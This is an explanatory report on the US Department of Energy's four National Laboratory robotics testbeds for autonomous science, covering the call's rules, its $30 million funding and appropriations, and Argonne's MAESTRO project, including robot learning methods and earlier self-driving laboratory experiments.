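# The US Department of Energy's $30 million robotics testbeds for autonomous science

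## What the Department of Energy announced, and what a robotics testbed is

On October 8, 2026, the Office of Science of the US Department of Energy selected four projects to build robotics testbeds: shared setups in which researchers train robots to do laboratory work and measure how well they do it. The longer-term aim is laboratories that run experiments with little human help. Planned funding comes to $30 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Robotics and Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), the call for proposals that opened the competition in May. Only $2 million of that is fiscal 2026 money, and the rest depends on future budgets. A different National Laboratory leads each project. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) lists them:

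- MAESTRO (Modular Autonomous Experimentation through Self-improving Testbeds for Robotic Operations), under Argonne in Illinois, is about robots that improve with use.
- DART (DOE AI Robotics Testbed to Generalize Autonomous Science), under Brookhaven in New York, is about working out when scientists can rely on a robot.
- TRACE (Testbed for Robotics and Autonomy in Connected Experiments), under Oak Ridge in Tennessee, is about standard connections between robots, instruments and software.
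- SPIRE (in full, a "Source-to-Discovery Platform" for instruments, robots and embodied AI at the department's photon-science facilities), under SLAC in California, is about automating experiments that use X-rays and electrons.

The department expects the teams to produce open software, reusable robot skills, simulated environments, benchmark tasks, datasets, trained models, safety practices and training material. It wrote that the objective is "not simply to produce four impressive robotics demonstrations". It also described the projects as a sequence in which MAESTRO develops abilities, DART stress-tests them, TRACE packages them for other laboratories to run, and SPIRE uses them at a large facility. In practice, the projects will probably overlap. All four teams plan to build some kind of simulated counterpart to their equipment, for instance, and MAESTRO and TRACE both plan to develop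 reusable robot skills.

### The laboratories and their funder

The National Laboratories are the department's 17 research centers. Contractors run all but one of them for the government. Stanford University, for example, runs SLAC.

The Office of Science is the part of the department that funds basic research in physics, chemistry, computing and neighboring fields. One of its programs, Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), is funding the testbeds. Robotics is slightly unusual for ASCR, which mostly supports work on supercomputers, networks and applied mathematics. In keeping with that focus, it asked for projects driven by computer science and ruled out proposals that mainly served a single scientific application. A project might lead to a better battery, but ASCR is paying for equipment and methods that also work on other problems.

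All four lead laboratories also operate user facilities, which are large government-funded instruments, such as SLAC's X-ray laser and Oak Ridge's neutron source, that outside scientists apply to use. Visiting scientists compete for time on these instruments and get a fixed amount, so they lose some of it if a sample holder jams. Automated laboratory equipment is starting to become available on similar terms. *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access* (Stiffler, 2026) reports on a groundbreaking at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for a facility where researchers will use automated tools to study microbes at no charge.

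### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which is building several prototypes, describes this as a closed loop that replaces the usual sequence, in which a scientist designs, performs and then analyzes each experiment. For example, suppose a battery group wants to know which mixture of two salts and a solvent conducts electricity best.

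1. Software proposes a mixture. It holds a statistical model of the results so far, which gives two numbers for every mixture *x* that nobody has tried: a predicted conductivity μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). A common rule is to pick the mixture with the largest μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), where κ sets how adventurous the search is. If one mixture has a prediction of 10 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and another has a prediction of 9 with an uncertainty of 2, then with κ = 1 the scores are 10.5 and 11, and the software picks the second. With κ = 0 it would pick the first and learn less.
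2. Machines prepare the sample. They weigh the salts, dispense the solvent, close the vial and shake it.
3. An instrument measures it, in this case a conductivity meter at a fixed temperature.
4. Software analyzes the reading. It turns the raw signal into a conductivity, checks for signs of a bad measurement such as an air bubble, and adds the result to the model.
5. The software chooses again, now with one more data point, and the loop continues until the group runs out of salt, time or interest.

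People still decide what is worth looking for, which ingredients to allow and what the answer means, which is why Oak Ridge puts scientists at the center of the process. They also have to watch for errors that the loop could carry into later experiments. If a robot half-fills a vial and no one notices, the software gets a false number and plans the next experiment around it.

### Automation, autonomy and the slow step

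Laboratories have used robots for decades, but most of them only repeat programmed motions. A pipetting machine, for example, moves to a set position, draws up a set amount of liquid, and releases it at another position. It does this very well, but if someone leaves the rack two centimeters to the left, it repeats the same motions in the wrong place. Such a machine is automated but not autonomous, because an autonomous system chooses or adapts its actions.

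A system can choose which experiment to run, as the software in the battery example does, or it can adapt its movements, for example by detecting that the rack has shifted and reaching for the vial in its new position. People often confuse these two abilities, but a laboratory can have the first without the second. Its software may plan experiments cleverly while its machines follow a fixed script and a graduate student handles the exceptions.

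The testbeds are largely meant to develop the second kind. In its call, the Department of Energy said it wants robots that learn and refine laboratory skills from human demonstrations, supervised operation and data. This is a form of embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or instrument. The department cited one possible approach, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A team would adapt a general model of this type to laboratory tasks using a small number of examples.

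The money is for robots because physical handling often takes most of the time in an experiment. If a mixture in the battery example takes 40 minutes to prepare and measure by hand and one minute to analyze on a computer, making the computer ten times faster saves 54 seconds out of 41 minutes, or about 2 percent. A robot that handles the vials no faster than a person but works through the night can complete 35 mixtures in a day, compared with 11 in an eight-hour shift.

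Laboratory work is hard to automate because laboratories are full of objects designed for human fingers. The department singled out repetitive and "contact-rich" tasks as bottlenecks. Contact-rich tasks, such as starting a screw cap on its thread, depend on touch and force. A camera can show that the cap is on the vial without showing that it is crooked. Old instruments with doors, latches and buttons may also have no way to receive commands from a computer. Some samples are radioactive, toxic or hot, which limits how long a person can stand next to them.

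Autonomous laboratories already run around the clock on work ranging from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, as Sisson (2026) reported in June in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. But graduate students still have to fix the robots. One measurement the department wants from the testbeds is the mean time between human interventions, or how long the robots run on average before a person has to step in.

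### What a testbed is

The department defines a testbed as a "dedicated, controlled, and modular physical and/or simulated environment" for integrating, training and evaluating robots. A physical one might look like the battery group's bench, which holds a robot arm, a rack of vials, a liquid dispenser and the conductivity meter.

A robot skill is a reusable unit of behavior that many workflows can call, such as removing the cap from a vial. This skill has a starting condition (a capped vial at a known place), a result (an open vial, nothing spilled) and a way to tell whether it worked. Once the skill exists, other researchers, such as a chemist who tests water samples, can use it without programming the motion again.

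Before the arm handles real glassware, the group can rehearse the task on a digital twin. Unlike an ordinary simulation, a twin is kept matched to this particular bench, so if somebody moves the meter, the twin has to change too. The arm can then drop vials in rehearsal without breaking real ones.

Orchestration is the software that controls what instruments, robots and computers do, and in what order. Here it sends the arm to fetch vial 31, waits for the meter to reach the right temperature, starts the reading, passes the number to the analysis program and holds back vial 32 while the meter is busy. This takes little intelligence, but every device must be able to accept commands and report its state.

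Provenance is the record of how a result came about, including the batch of salt, the amount of solvent, the temperature, the software version, and any human intervention, such as a student restarting the gripper from home at 3:10 a.m. If mixture 31 looks suspiciously good, the chemist checks this record first.

The bench becomes a testbed when its main purpose is to find out how well the setup works before a working laboratory relies on it. Finding the best electrolyte is then secondary. The group measures how often uncapping succeeds, how long each result takes and how often a person steps in. Then it swaps in a different arm, or a vial with a wider neck, and repeats the measurements. This second round tests transfer, which means getting a skill learned on one robot, instrument or site to work on another. The definition allows a simulated environment, but the department excluded AI software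 that is neither tested on physical robots nor designed together with them.

### The Genesis Mission and the other awards of October 8

The testbeds were a small part of what the department announced that day. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) led with $159 million in awards under the Genesis Mission, $96 million for early-career researchers, a graduate fellowship program and a quantum computing effort.

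The Genesis Mission is the federal government's main program for using AI in science. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, and 15 federal agencies take part, according to the government site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The Department of Energy runs it, with Under Secretary for Science Darío Gil as director. According to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the centerpiece is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. The mission's stated goal is to double the country's scientific productivity.

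Most of the awards came in July 2026. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278, with 168 led by universities and 87 by National Laboratories. On October 8 the department added 12 Phase II projects, which share the $159 million, and 6 Phase I projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297.

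The four testbeds are almost certainly not among the 297 projects. They came from a separate competition under ASCR's own call, and the department announced them separately. Also, 278 plus 18 is 296, which leaves room for only one more project. SLAC (2026) also announced a Genesis project that day, but it concerns catalysis, the chemistry of speeding up reactions, and is unrelated to SPIRE. The Phase II list includes a different project called MAESTRO, which is led by the University of California, Irvine and concerns geothermal energy.

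The testbeds are related to Genesis, though they are accounted for separately. In its call, ASCR asked for infrastructure that the Genesis platform could adopt, and the department had already funded robotics as part of Genesis. In December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), it funded 14 projects in robotics, automated laboratories and the autonomous control of large experiments.

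### "Super Intelligence"

The October announcement mostly uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the May call used "AI", but the two terms refer to the same technology. Trump told the United Nations on September 22 that US documents would switch to the new term, and on September 29 he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The order's central instruction, quoted in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026), is for the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits.

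This conflicts with an older usage. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and that some agencies still write "AI". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. At the end of September, Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions had not changed for the time being.

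In the testbed documents, "SI" means AI and does not imply that any system surpasses people. The "SI agents" that Oak Ridge plans to connect in TRACE are what the department would have called AI agents in May. The project names still use the older term. The A in DART stands for AI, and SPIRE's full title includes "Embodied AI".

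## How the projects were chosen, and where the $30 million comes from

The four projects won a lab call, a funding competition in which only National Laboratories may lead proposals. The Department of Energy issued the call, LAB 26-3601, on May 14, 2026. Laboratories had only two weeks to settle on a plan, find partners, and send a letter of intent, which was due May 28. The department held its explanatory webinar two days before that deadline. Full proposals were due July 24, and the department named the winners eleven weeks later, on October 8.

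### The rules of the competition

According to the webinar slides, *Robotics & Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Kapoor, 2026), any of the 17 National Laboratories could apply, but each could lead only one proposal. A proposal could contain up to three testbeds, which the department called thrusts. Universities and companies could join as partners and receive part of the money.

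Every thrust needed at least one collaborator from outside the department's laboratories, and a company as a collaborator or adviser. The company could work unpaid, but according to the DOE Office of Science's *DOE Announces 2026 Lab Call on Robotics and Automation Testbeds* (2026), its role had to be "substantive", for example helping to connect hardware and software or planning how the technology would reach users. On a plain reading, one robot manufacturer with a subcontract could meet both requirements. Involving the manufacturer is useful in practice because skills that a laboratory wrote for a robot arm may stop working if the manufacturer changes the arm's control software.

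Besides software that never meets a robot and projects that serve a single scientific application, the department ruled out:

- work without a substantial robotics or automation component;
- medical, agricultural, warehouse and consumer robots, unless the work carries over to the department's own laboratory science;
- pure teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance, if it has no path toward autonomy;
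- projects mainly about cybersecurity, networking or running buildings.

Under the rule on teleoperation, a team could not propose to have a person operate a robot permanently. A person can still operate one to train it, since the department wants robots to learn from human demonstrations. For example, a chemist can steer an arm through uncapping a vial 50 times so that the robot learns from the recordings.

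Most of the other rules were meant to ensure that other people could reuse the equipment and methods. Kapoor asked for infrastructure for the wider community, "not one-off demonstrations", and contrasted it with a "single bespoke workflow". Suppose the battery group from the earlier example built a robot that found an excellent electrolyte but could handle only that group's vials and meter. Its proposal would be weak, even though the result would make a good paper. Each project still has to end with demonstrations in realistic settings, but these should show what the testbed makes possible beyond one isolated robot task.

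### Five ways to measure a testbed

Proposals also needed a plan for measuring performance in numbers. Kapoor suggested five measures, which would work roughly as follows on the battery bench:

- **Time to result** is how long the bench takes to get from a chosen mixture to a conductivity that the software can use.
- **Mean time between human interventions** is 12 hours if the arm runs for 60 hours and a student rescues it five times.
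- **Reproducibility and provenance** cover whether a repeat of mixture 31 gives the same reading, and whether the records would let a stranger carry out that repeat.
- **Task success rate** is the share of attempts that work, such as 97 vials uncapped out of 100.
- **Generalization across tasks or sites** covers transfer, for example to a new vial, robot or building.

A team could improve one of these figures at the expense of another. If the arm fails about once in every 200 vials, running it at half speed doubles the time between interventions, from 12 hours to 24, but the arm still fails just as often per vial. Each result also takes longer, so a reader who sees both figures will notice the tradeoff.

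The five measures were suggestions, and the slides gave no target values. Each team wrote its own evaluation plan, which makes sense for projects as different as a general robotics workshop and an X-ray laser but could make their results hard to compare. A laboratory with a 95 percent success rate may have handled easier vials than one with a 90 percent rate. Generalization is probably the hardest of the five to measure, because it requires a second task or a second site, and it is also closest to what the department says it is paying for.

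### From pathfinding to working facilities

The call came from Advanced Computing Technology (ACT), a part of ASCR that tests new hardware and software for science. Its interests include quantum computers and light-based (photonic) devices as well as robots. Kapoor described a sequence of three steps that ACT uses to bring a technology from research into regular service:

1. In pathfinding testbeds, researchers explore a technology quickly with companies and universities, and they try several approaches at once.
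2. In advanced prototypes, teams develop the hardware and software until both are ready for larger trials.
3. In technology scaling testbeds, they run the prototypes at the scale of a user facility.

The technology should move up in "technology readiness level" at each step. This scale usually runs from one, for a basic principle, to nine, for a system proven in use. For the battery group, pathfinding might mean comparing three kinds of gripper. A prototype would be one gripper, with its software, that handles vials reliably for weeks. A scaling testbed might use 20 of these grippers to handle samples that visiting scientists bring.

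The robotics testbeds seem to fit best at the first step, pathfinding, because the department asked for outside partners, allowed several thrusts in one proposal and let the teams choose their learning methods. But the fit is loose, since integrated demonstrations in realistic settings sound more like prototypes, and the department expects SPIRE to try out autonomy in operating a large facility. If most of the work is pathfinding, a project could do everything it proposed and its robots could still need years of development before an ordinary user facility can depend on them.

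### Choosing four

In its October announcement, the Department of Energy gave priority to projects that would build reusable infrastructure, advance learning-based autonomy, show transfer between instruments or laboratories, combine robotics with AI and advanced computing, and complement the other projects selected.

A laboratory could aim for the first four, which follow from the call, but the fifth depended on what the other applicants proposed. A strong proposal could have lost because it resembled a slightly stronger one. The fifth also suggests that the sequence in the announcement, from developing abilities at Argonne to using them at SLAC, came partly from how the department combined the proposals it received. The department had one earlier chance to influence the mix of proposals, because it planned to answer the letters of intent by June 22, a month before full proposals were due.

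The department's wish for complementary projects may also explain why it chose four instead of the two or three it had expected, though it has not said so.

### The 2025 round

At least three of the four winning laboratories already had robotics funding from the department. The DOE Office of Science's list of 2025 awards includes robot assistants at Argonne, humanoid robots at Brookhaven and a testbed for AI agents at Oak Ridge. The new call explicitly allowed laboratories with related funding to apply. Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Berkeley also had robotics projects on the list but lead none of the testbeds, though they may not have applied.

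These awards belonged to a much larger round in December 2025, worth more than $320 million. insideHPC lists its four parts:

- the American Science Cloud, which hosts data and AI models for researchers;
- the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which builds AI models for science and engineering;
- the 14 robotics and automation projects;
- 37 awards for preparing scientific data and developing AI models from it.

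The department described the aim of the 14 robotics projects in nearly the same words it used for the testbeds five months later, so the new call looks like a continuation. The main change is the emphasis on shared infrastructure. Several of the 2025 project titles name a particular use, such as biomanufacturing or the study of plant and microbial traits, whereas the 2026 call excluded projects that serve only one application.

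It is unclear how much of the $320 million went to robots. The posted list totals $87 million, but only about ten of its entries concern robotics or automated laboratories, and four of those are different laboratories' shares of one project. The list also includes a warning that selection for negotiations "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding".

The 2025 awards drew partly on money Congress had already provided through the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025, which the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut. Most of the money for the testbeds, by contrast, depends on budgets that Congress has yet to settle.

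### Dividing $30 million by four

Kapoor told applicants to expect two or three awards of $3 million to $5 million a year for three years, totaling $30 million. That total would cover two awards at $5 million a year or three at about $3.33 million a year. Four awards would exceed it, since they would cost $36 million over three years even at the minimum of $3 million a year.

The department chose four projects anyway and left the total at $30 million. An even split would give each project $7.5 million, or $2.5 million a year over the three years set in the call. That is a sixth below the bottom of the expected range, $3 million a year. The actual shares may be unequal, but at least one project must fall below the range, because three projects at $3 million a year would use $27 million and leave the fourth with $1 million a year. Either some teams asked for less than the department expected,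 or some will have to do less than they proposed.

Suppose a laboratory spends $400,000 a year on each researcher, including overhead. Then $2.5 million would pay for six researchers for a year and leave $100,000 for robots. A project with three thrusts would have two people on each, or fewer if university partners took a share of the money. This is enough to build something useful, particularly at laboratories that already own the instruments, but it is modest for a plan that includes digital twins, robot training, safety work, benchmarks and open software.

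The $2 million of fiscal 2026 money is 6.7 percent of the total, an average of $500,000 per project. If the four projects together spend $10 million a year, the $2 million will last about ten weeks.

### What "subject to appropriations" means

Congress normally funds federal agencies one year at a time, through 12 appropriations bills for a fiscal year that begins on October 1. Agencies generally may not commit money that Congress has not yet provided. The department can therefore plan a three-year project, but it pays for the project year by year as Congress provides the money. "Subject to appropriations" means that the other $28 million is planned but not guaranteed. If Congress provides less than expected, ASCR can pay less, pay later or end a project early.

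Congress does not have to vote on the testbeds themselves, because the budget table in the DOE Office of Science's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists the entire Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) program as a single line of about $1.1 billion. ASCR's managers have to fund the testbeds from that amount, along with everything else the program pays for. The table below combines that document's figures with figures for the House bill from Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) and the Exchange Monitor (2026).

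| | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, president's request | Fiscal 2027, House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCR | $1.116 billion | $1.104 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | $8.53 billion |

The president's request would cut the Office of Science by 13 percent but ASCR by only 1 percent, or $11.9 million. If the remaining $28 million arrives in equal parts over three fiscal years, the testbeds will need $9.3 million a year, about 0.8 percent of the requested ASCR budget. ASCR could afford that under either proposal. The greater risk is that ASCR gives priority to something else. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the request would increase spending on supercomputers. If ASCR's total stays flat, other work would have to shrink to make room.

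The facilities where the robots might eventually work could face larger cuts. Basic Energy Sciences, the Office of Science program that is paying for an upgrade to SLAC's X-ray laser, would lose 15 percent of its funding under the request.

But the request is a poor guide to what Congress will do. Zhang notes that the president proposed a 14 percent cut to the Office of Science a year earlier. Congress instead raised the office's budget from $8.24 billion to $8.25 billion and gave ASCR almost 8 percent more. The bill that the House committee approved on May 20 would again reject the cut and give ASCR $59 million more than it has now.

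A shortfall at ASCR would be harder to cover with money for the Genesis Mission. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to oversee Genesis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), it wanted to transfer the money from unspent infrastructure funds, but the House committee left the transfer out of its bill.

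The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted its own energy and water bill on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year began, and the House and Senate still have to agree on one version. Such delays are common. The fiscal 2026 bill, which provided the testbeds' first $2 million, became law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into that fiscal year.

In the meantime, the department is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies at roughly their existing funding levels. The House cleared it on September 1 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and it lasts through December 11. For ASCR, the existing level is slightly higher than the president's request. But managers who do not know their final budget will probably be careful about large early payments, and the testbeds need early payments to buy robots and hire people to run them.

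Another extension looks likely. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, as expecting a continuing resolution until February or March. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated December 8, would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027. It includes full-year bills for Congress's operations, military construction and veterans' programs but none for energy and water, so ASCR could be more than five months into the fiscal year before it knows its full-year budget.

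## MAESTRO at Argonne: robots that improve with use

MAESTRO aims to build laboratory robots that get better at a task the more they do it. According to the Department of Energy, Argonne will have a central robotics sandbox and several proving grounds closer to working science. The team will use them to test whether robots improve with use and whether their skills carry over to other instruments, workflows and laboratories. The plan also includes reusable skills, digital twins, world models, safety mechanisms and agent-based orchestration, in which AI agents rather than a fixed program decide what the machines do next.

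The department named no investigators, partners, instruments or numerical targets, and Argonne does not appear to have published its own account. The project must have outside partners, since the call required them. It probably builds on Argonne's existing robots and software, which are much better documented.

### How a robot could learn to load a plate

Much laboratory work uses 96-well plates, plastic trays roughly the size of a hand with 96 small wells for liquid. Suppose Argonne wants a robot arm to load these plates into a plate reader, an instrument that shines light through each well. The arm has to set each plate flat in a holder only slightly larger than the plate.

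Someone first has to show the robot what to do. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot tests explains the usual method. A person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Each recording pairs an observation *o*ₜ, the camera images and joint positions at time *t*, with the movement the person commanded, *a*ₜ. In imitation learning, the model, or policy π, learns to produce the person's movement from the same observation by minimizing the total error, Σ‖π(*o*ₜ) − *a*ₜ‖².

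A small error can grow until the policy fails. If the arm drifts 3 millimeters to the left, the camera image no longer matches any of the recordings, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Demonstrators can limit this by starting some recordings from bad positions and correcting them. The policy can also predict several movements at a time, which leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. *Pipette* (2026), a paper on simulated biology laboratories, describes one such method, ACT, as a strong baseline for fine manipulation.

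Robots may need a sense of touch less than one would expect. The company Physical Intelligence got a robot to insert a key using cameras alone by adding more demonstrations, though the test designer had assumed the task would require force sensing. Plates could be harder, since many are transparent and cameras have trouble with transparent objects.

Collecting hundreds of demonstrations for every skill takes a long time. Adapting a general vision-language-action model should require fewer, but most of these models learned from household and tabletop tasks. *LabVLA* (2026) notes that the usual training data rarely include pipettes, centrifuges or transparent liquids, and addresses this by generating laboratory demonstrations in simulation. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) instead describes altering camera images during training to imitate glare and overexposure, then testing the robot on tasks such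 as loading centrifuge tubes and twisting caps.

A world model lets the robot compare movements before making one. It predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action: *s*ₜ₊₁ ≈ *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). If it predicts that lowering the plate now would leave a corner on the rim of the holder, the robot can first shift the plate 2 millimeters to the right. A digital twin can make similar predictions, but engineers build most of it from known shapes and physics. A world model learns from recordings, so it can learn effects that nobody measured, such as a worn gripper that lets plates slip. Its predictions are unreliable in situations the recordings do not cover. The department has not explained how MAESTRO would combine the world model with the digital twin.

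AI agents can use a twin in the same way. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes agents that write commands for a liquid-handling robot and test them on a copy of the laboratory's digital twin. In supervised runs, a person then had to approve the exact script that had passed.

Now suppose the arm loads 50 plates a day and gets 96 percent of them right. After 30 days, Argonne has records of about 60 failures, each with video, the arm's path and a note on what a person did to fix it. If 40 of them involve plates from one supplier that are half a millimeter wider than the rest, the team can record new demonstrations with those plates and retrain the policy. The team then compares the old and new versions on fresh plates before switching to the new one, and later tries the skill on a different reader to see whether it transfers.

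Comparing the old and new versions takes many test loads. Even if retraining eliminates all 40 of those failures, the failure rate only drops from 4 percent to 1.3 percent. In 100 loads of each, the old version would fail about four times and the new one about once, a difference that could easily be luck. The team would need roughly 550 loads of each version to be reasonably sure that retraining helped, or 11 days of work per version.

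### How a robot could learn bad habits

All of this depends on knowing which attempts worked. Suppose the arm loads 1,000 plates: 900 sit flat, 60 jam and set off an alarm, and 40 sit slightly crooked but still allow the plate reader to close. The reader reports success for the crooked plates, although its measurements of them are wrong. Argonne's records would then show a success rate of 94 percent instead of the true 90 percent, and anyone who retrained the robot on the 940 recorded successes would be including 40 failures.

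Selecting which successes to keep can make the mistakes more common. Perhaps the crooked loads are quick because the arm skips a final nudge that straightens the plate. If the team wants a faster robot and keeps only the fastest half of the successes, all 40 crooked loads could end up among the remaining 470, which doubles their share to 8.5 percent. The next version would skip the nudge more often. If it also jammed less often, its recorded success rate would rise even though more of those successes were crooked loads.

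Labels can be wrong in other ways. The arm may place a plate correctly just before the reader's software crashes, so that a good movement counts as a failure. Or a student may straighten a plate by hand without recording it, so that a poor placement counts as a success.

The best protection is a check that does not rely on the instrument's own report. The team could put a dye of known strength in one corner well of every plate, where a crooked plate would probably give an odd reading. It could also inspect a random sample of the supposed successes. In the example, inspecting 100 of the 940 would leave only about a 1 percent chance of missing every crooked plate. Finding such hidden failures is closer to the purpose of DART, the Brookhaven project.

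### Carts, modules and MADSci

Much of Argonne's equipment comes from its Rapid Prototyping Lab, where researchers develop and test automated experiments. *Towards a Modular Architecture for Science Factories* (Vescovi, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2023) describes instruments on interchangeable carts. Each cart was 75 centimeters square and about a meter high, with its own computer, power supply and overhead camera. In one setup, eight carts surrounded a robotic arm that slid along a two-meter rail and carried plates between them. People rolled the carts into place and secured them with pins, though the group hoped mobile robots would eventually do this.

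The carts were optional. The more important part was a common software interface, which let a program make the same six requests of any device:

- describe yourself and the actions you can perform;
- perform an action, such as sealing a plate;
- reset;
- report your remaining supplies;
- report whether you are idle, busy or in an error state;
- carry out a device-specific administrative command, such as returning to the home position.

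If a plate sealer breaks and Argonne buys a different brand, someone has to write software that translates these requests for the new machine, but the experiments that use a sealer can stay mostly the same. Vescovi and colleagues used the system with 15 kinds of equipment in four laboratories, in work that included copying DNA, growing bacteria and making color-changing polymers.

This made it easier to swap instruments, but the arms still relied on fixed plate positions, listed in a file for each setup. Vescovi and colleagues observed that automation generally becomes slower and less reliable as it becomes more flexible. MAESTRO would have to weaken that tradeoff, because a robot that can find a plate anywhere on the bench is of little use if it drops one in 20. The group had also built digital twins of its equipment, but in 2023 it was still planning to use them to predict collisions.

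Argonne has since replaced the original control software with MADSci, short for Modular Autonomous Discovery for Science. *MADSci* (Lewis, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that schedules steps, tracks samples and supplies, and keeps a central log of events. A workflow can refer to "the reader's tray" by name, and MADSci looks up its position when the step runs, so the reader can be moved without rewriting the workflow. Argonne National Laboratory's job advertisement *Assistant Software Engineer* mentions projects on energy storage, antimicrobials and medical isotopes that use MADSci, as well as collaborators at other laboratories. TRACE is mainly about connections between laboratories.

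MADSci would be a natural place to store data from MAESTRO's robots. It can log where each plate was and which commands failed, and it can store files such as video. But a plate placed crookedly would still count as a success unless someone added a check for it.

### The color-matching experiment of 2023

Argonne's best-documented test of unattended operation used five of these devices to mix dyes. In *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023) had the system match a medium gray using cyan, yellow, magenta and black. A good model of how the dyes mix and how the camera responds would give the answer directly, but the group deliberately did not use one because they wanted to test the loop.

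The arm carried a plate to a pipetting robot, which mixed the dyes in a well. The arm then carried the plate back to a webcam, and software measured the distance between the new color's red, green and blue values and the target's. An evolutionary algorithm chose the next recipes. It kept the best recipe so far and made the others by averaging two earlier recipes, randomly changing one, or starting from scratch.

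The group ran the experiment seven times with 128 colors each time, changing the batch size from run to run between 1 and 64. Smaller batches took longer but generally came closer to the target, probably because the algorithm got feedback more often. With batches of 64, it got feedback only once before the final batch. The evidence is thin because the group tried each batch size only once and the random starting colors affected the results.

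The longest run, which mixed one color at a time, lasted 8 hours and 12 minutes without human help. The instruments completed 387 commands, and each color took about four minutes. Mixing took 63 percent of the time and moving plates took the rest. Ginsburg and colleagues proposed using the same measures for other automated laboratories. They counted commands as well as hours because a slower machine takes longer to do the same work, which increases its time without human help.

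This is an impressive record for a small system. If each command had a 1 percent chance of failing, a run of 387 would finish without a failure only about 2 percent of the time. But this was the group's best run, so a typical one may have been less reliable. A command also counted as complete only if the instrument reported success, and that kind of label would not reveal a crooked plate. The webcam provided some protection by photographing the plate after every mix.

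By the end of the experiment, the software had learned a good recipe for gray, but the robot arm had not improved with use and still moved plates exactly as it had at the start.

### What Argonne has shown since

Argonne now runs autonomous laboratories that do real research. Argonne National Laboratory's *Inside Argonne's push toward autonomous scientific discovery* describes two of them. RAPID-200 works on materials and chemistry, and at the time of the article its arm was helping to make and test filtration membranes. RAPID-350 searches for peptides that kill antibiotic-resistant microbes. Researchers first test the machines with water or other harmless liquids in the Rapid Prototyping Lab. The article suggests that such laboratories could make discovery tens to hundreds of times faster, but it also says the system does not yet work faster than a human scientist.

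Another laboratory, Polybot, makes and tests electronic polymers. In March 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne-led AI “Adviser” Accelerates Robotic Design of Advanced Electronic Materials* (2026) announced an AI system that monitors Polybot's machine-learning algorithms during an experiment and adjusts them to find good materials faster. This system learns from experience to choose better experiments, while MAESTRO also has to improve the robot's movements.

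The closest existing project is RoSA, the Robot Scientific Assistant, which Argonne announced in May 2026. ASCR funds it too. Computer scientist Nicola Ferrier and computational scientist Arvind Ramanathan lead the project, according to Argonne's *Argonne researchers to develop learning-based robots as step toward a scientific assistant*. Their team plans to put sensors on scientists, record them at work, and train robots to imitate them. It will also sort common tasks by difficulty and precision, match each to a fixed, humanoid or hybrid robot, and test the robots in a virtual laboratory.

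Recording scientists at work is more convenient than asking them to steer a robot hundreds of times, but a gripper cannot simply copy a five-fingered hand, so the team will have to translate the movements. Ferrier hoped to show a fivefold improvement in how efficiently robots complete these tasks within a year, by about May 2027. If the team explains how it measures efficiency, the result would be an early sign of whether Argonne can deliver what MAESTRO promises.

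### General-purpose robots in November 2026

Argonne can draw on others' work in robot learning, because general AI models are getting better at controlling robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's new model as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that Google did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the task took.

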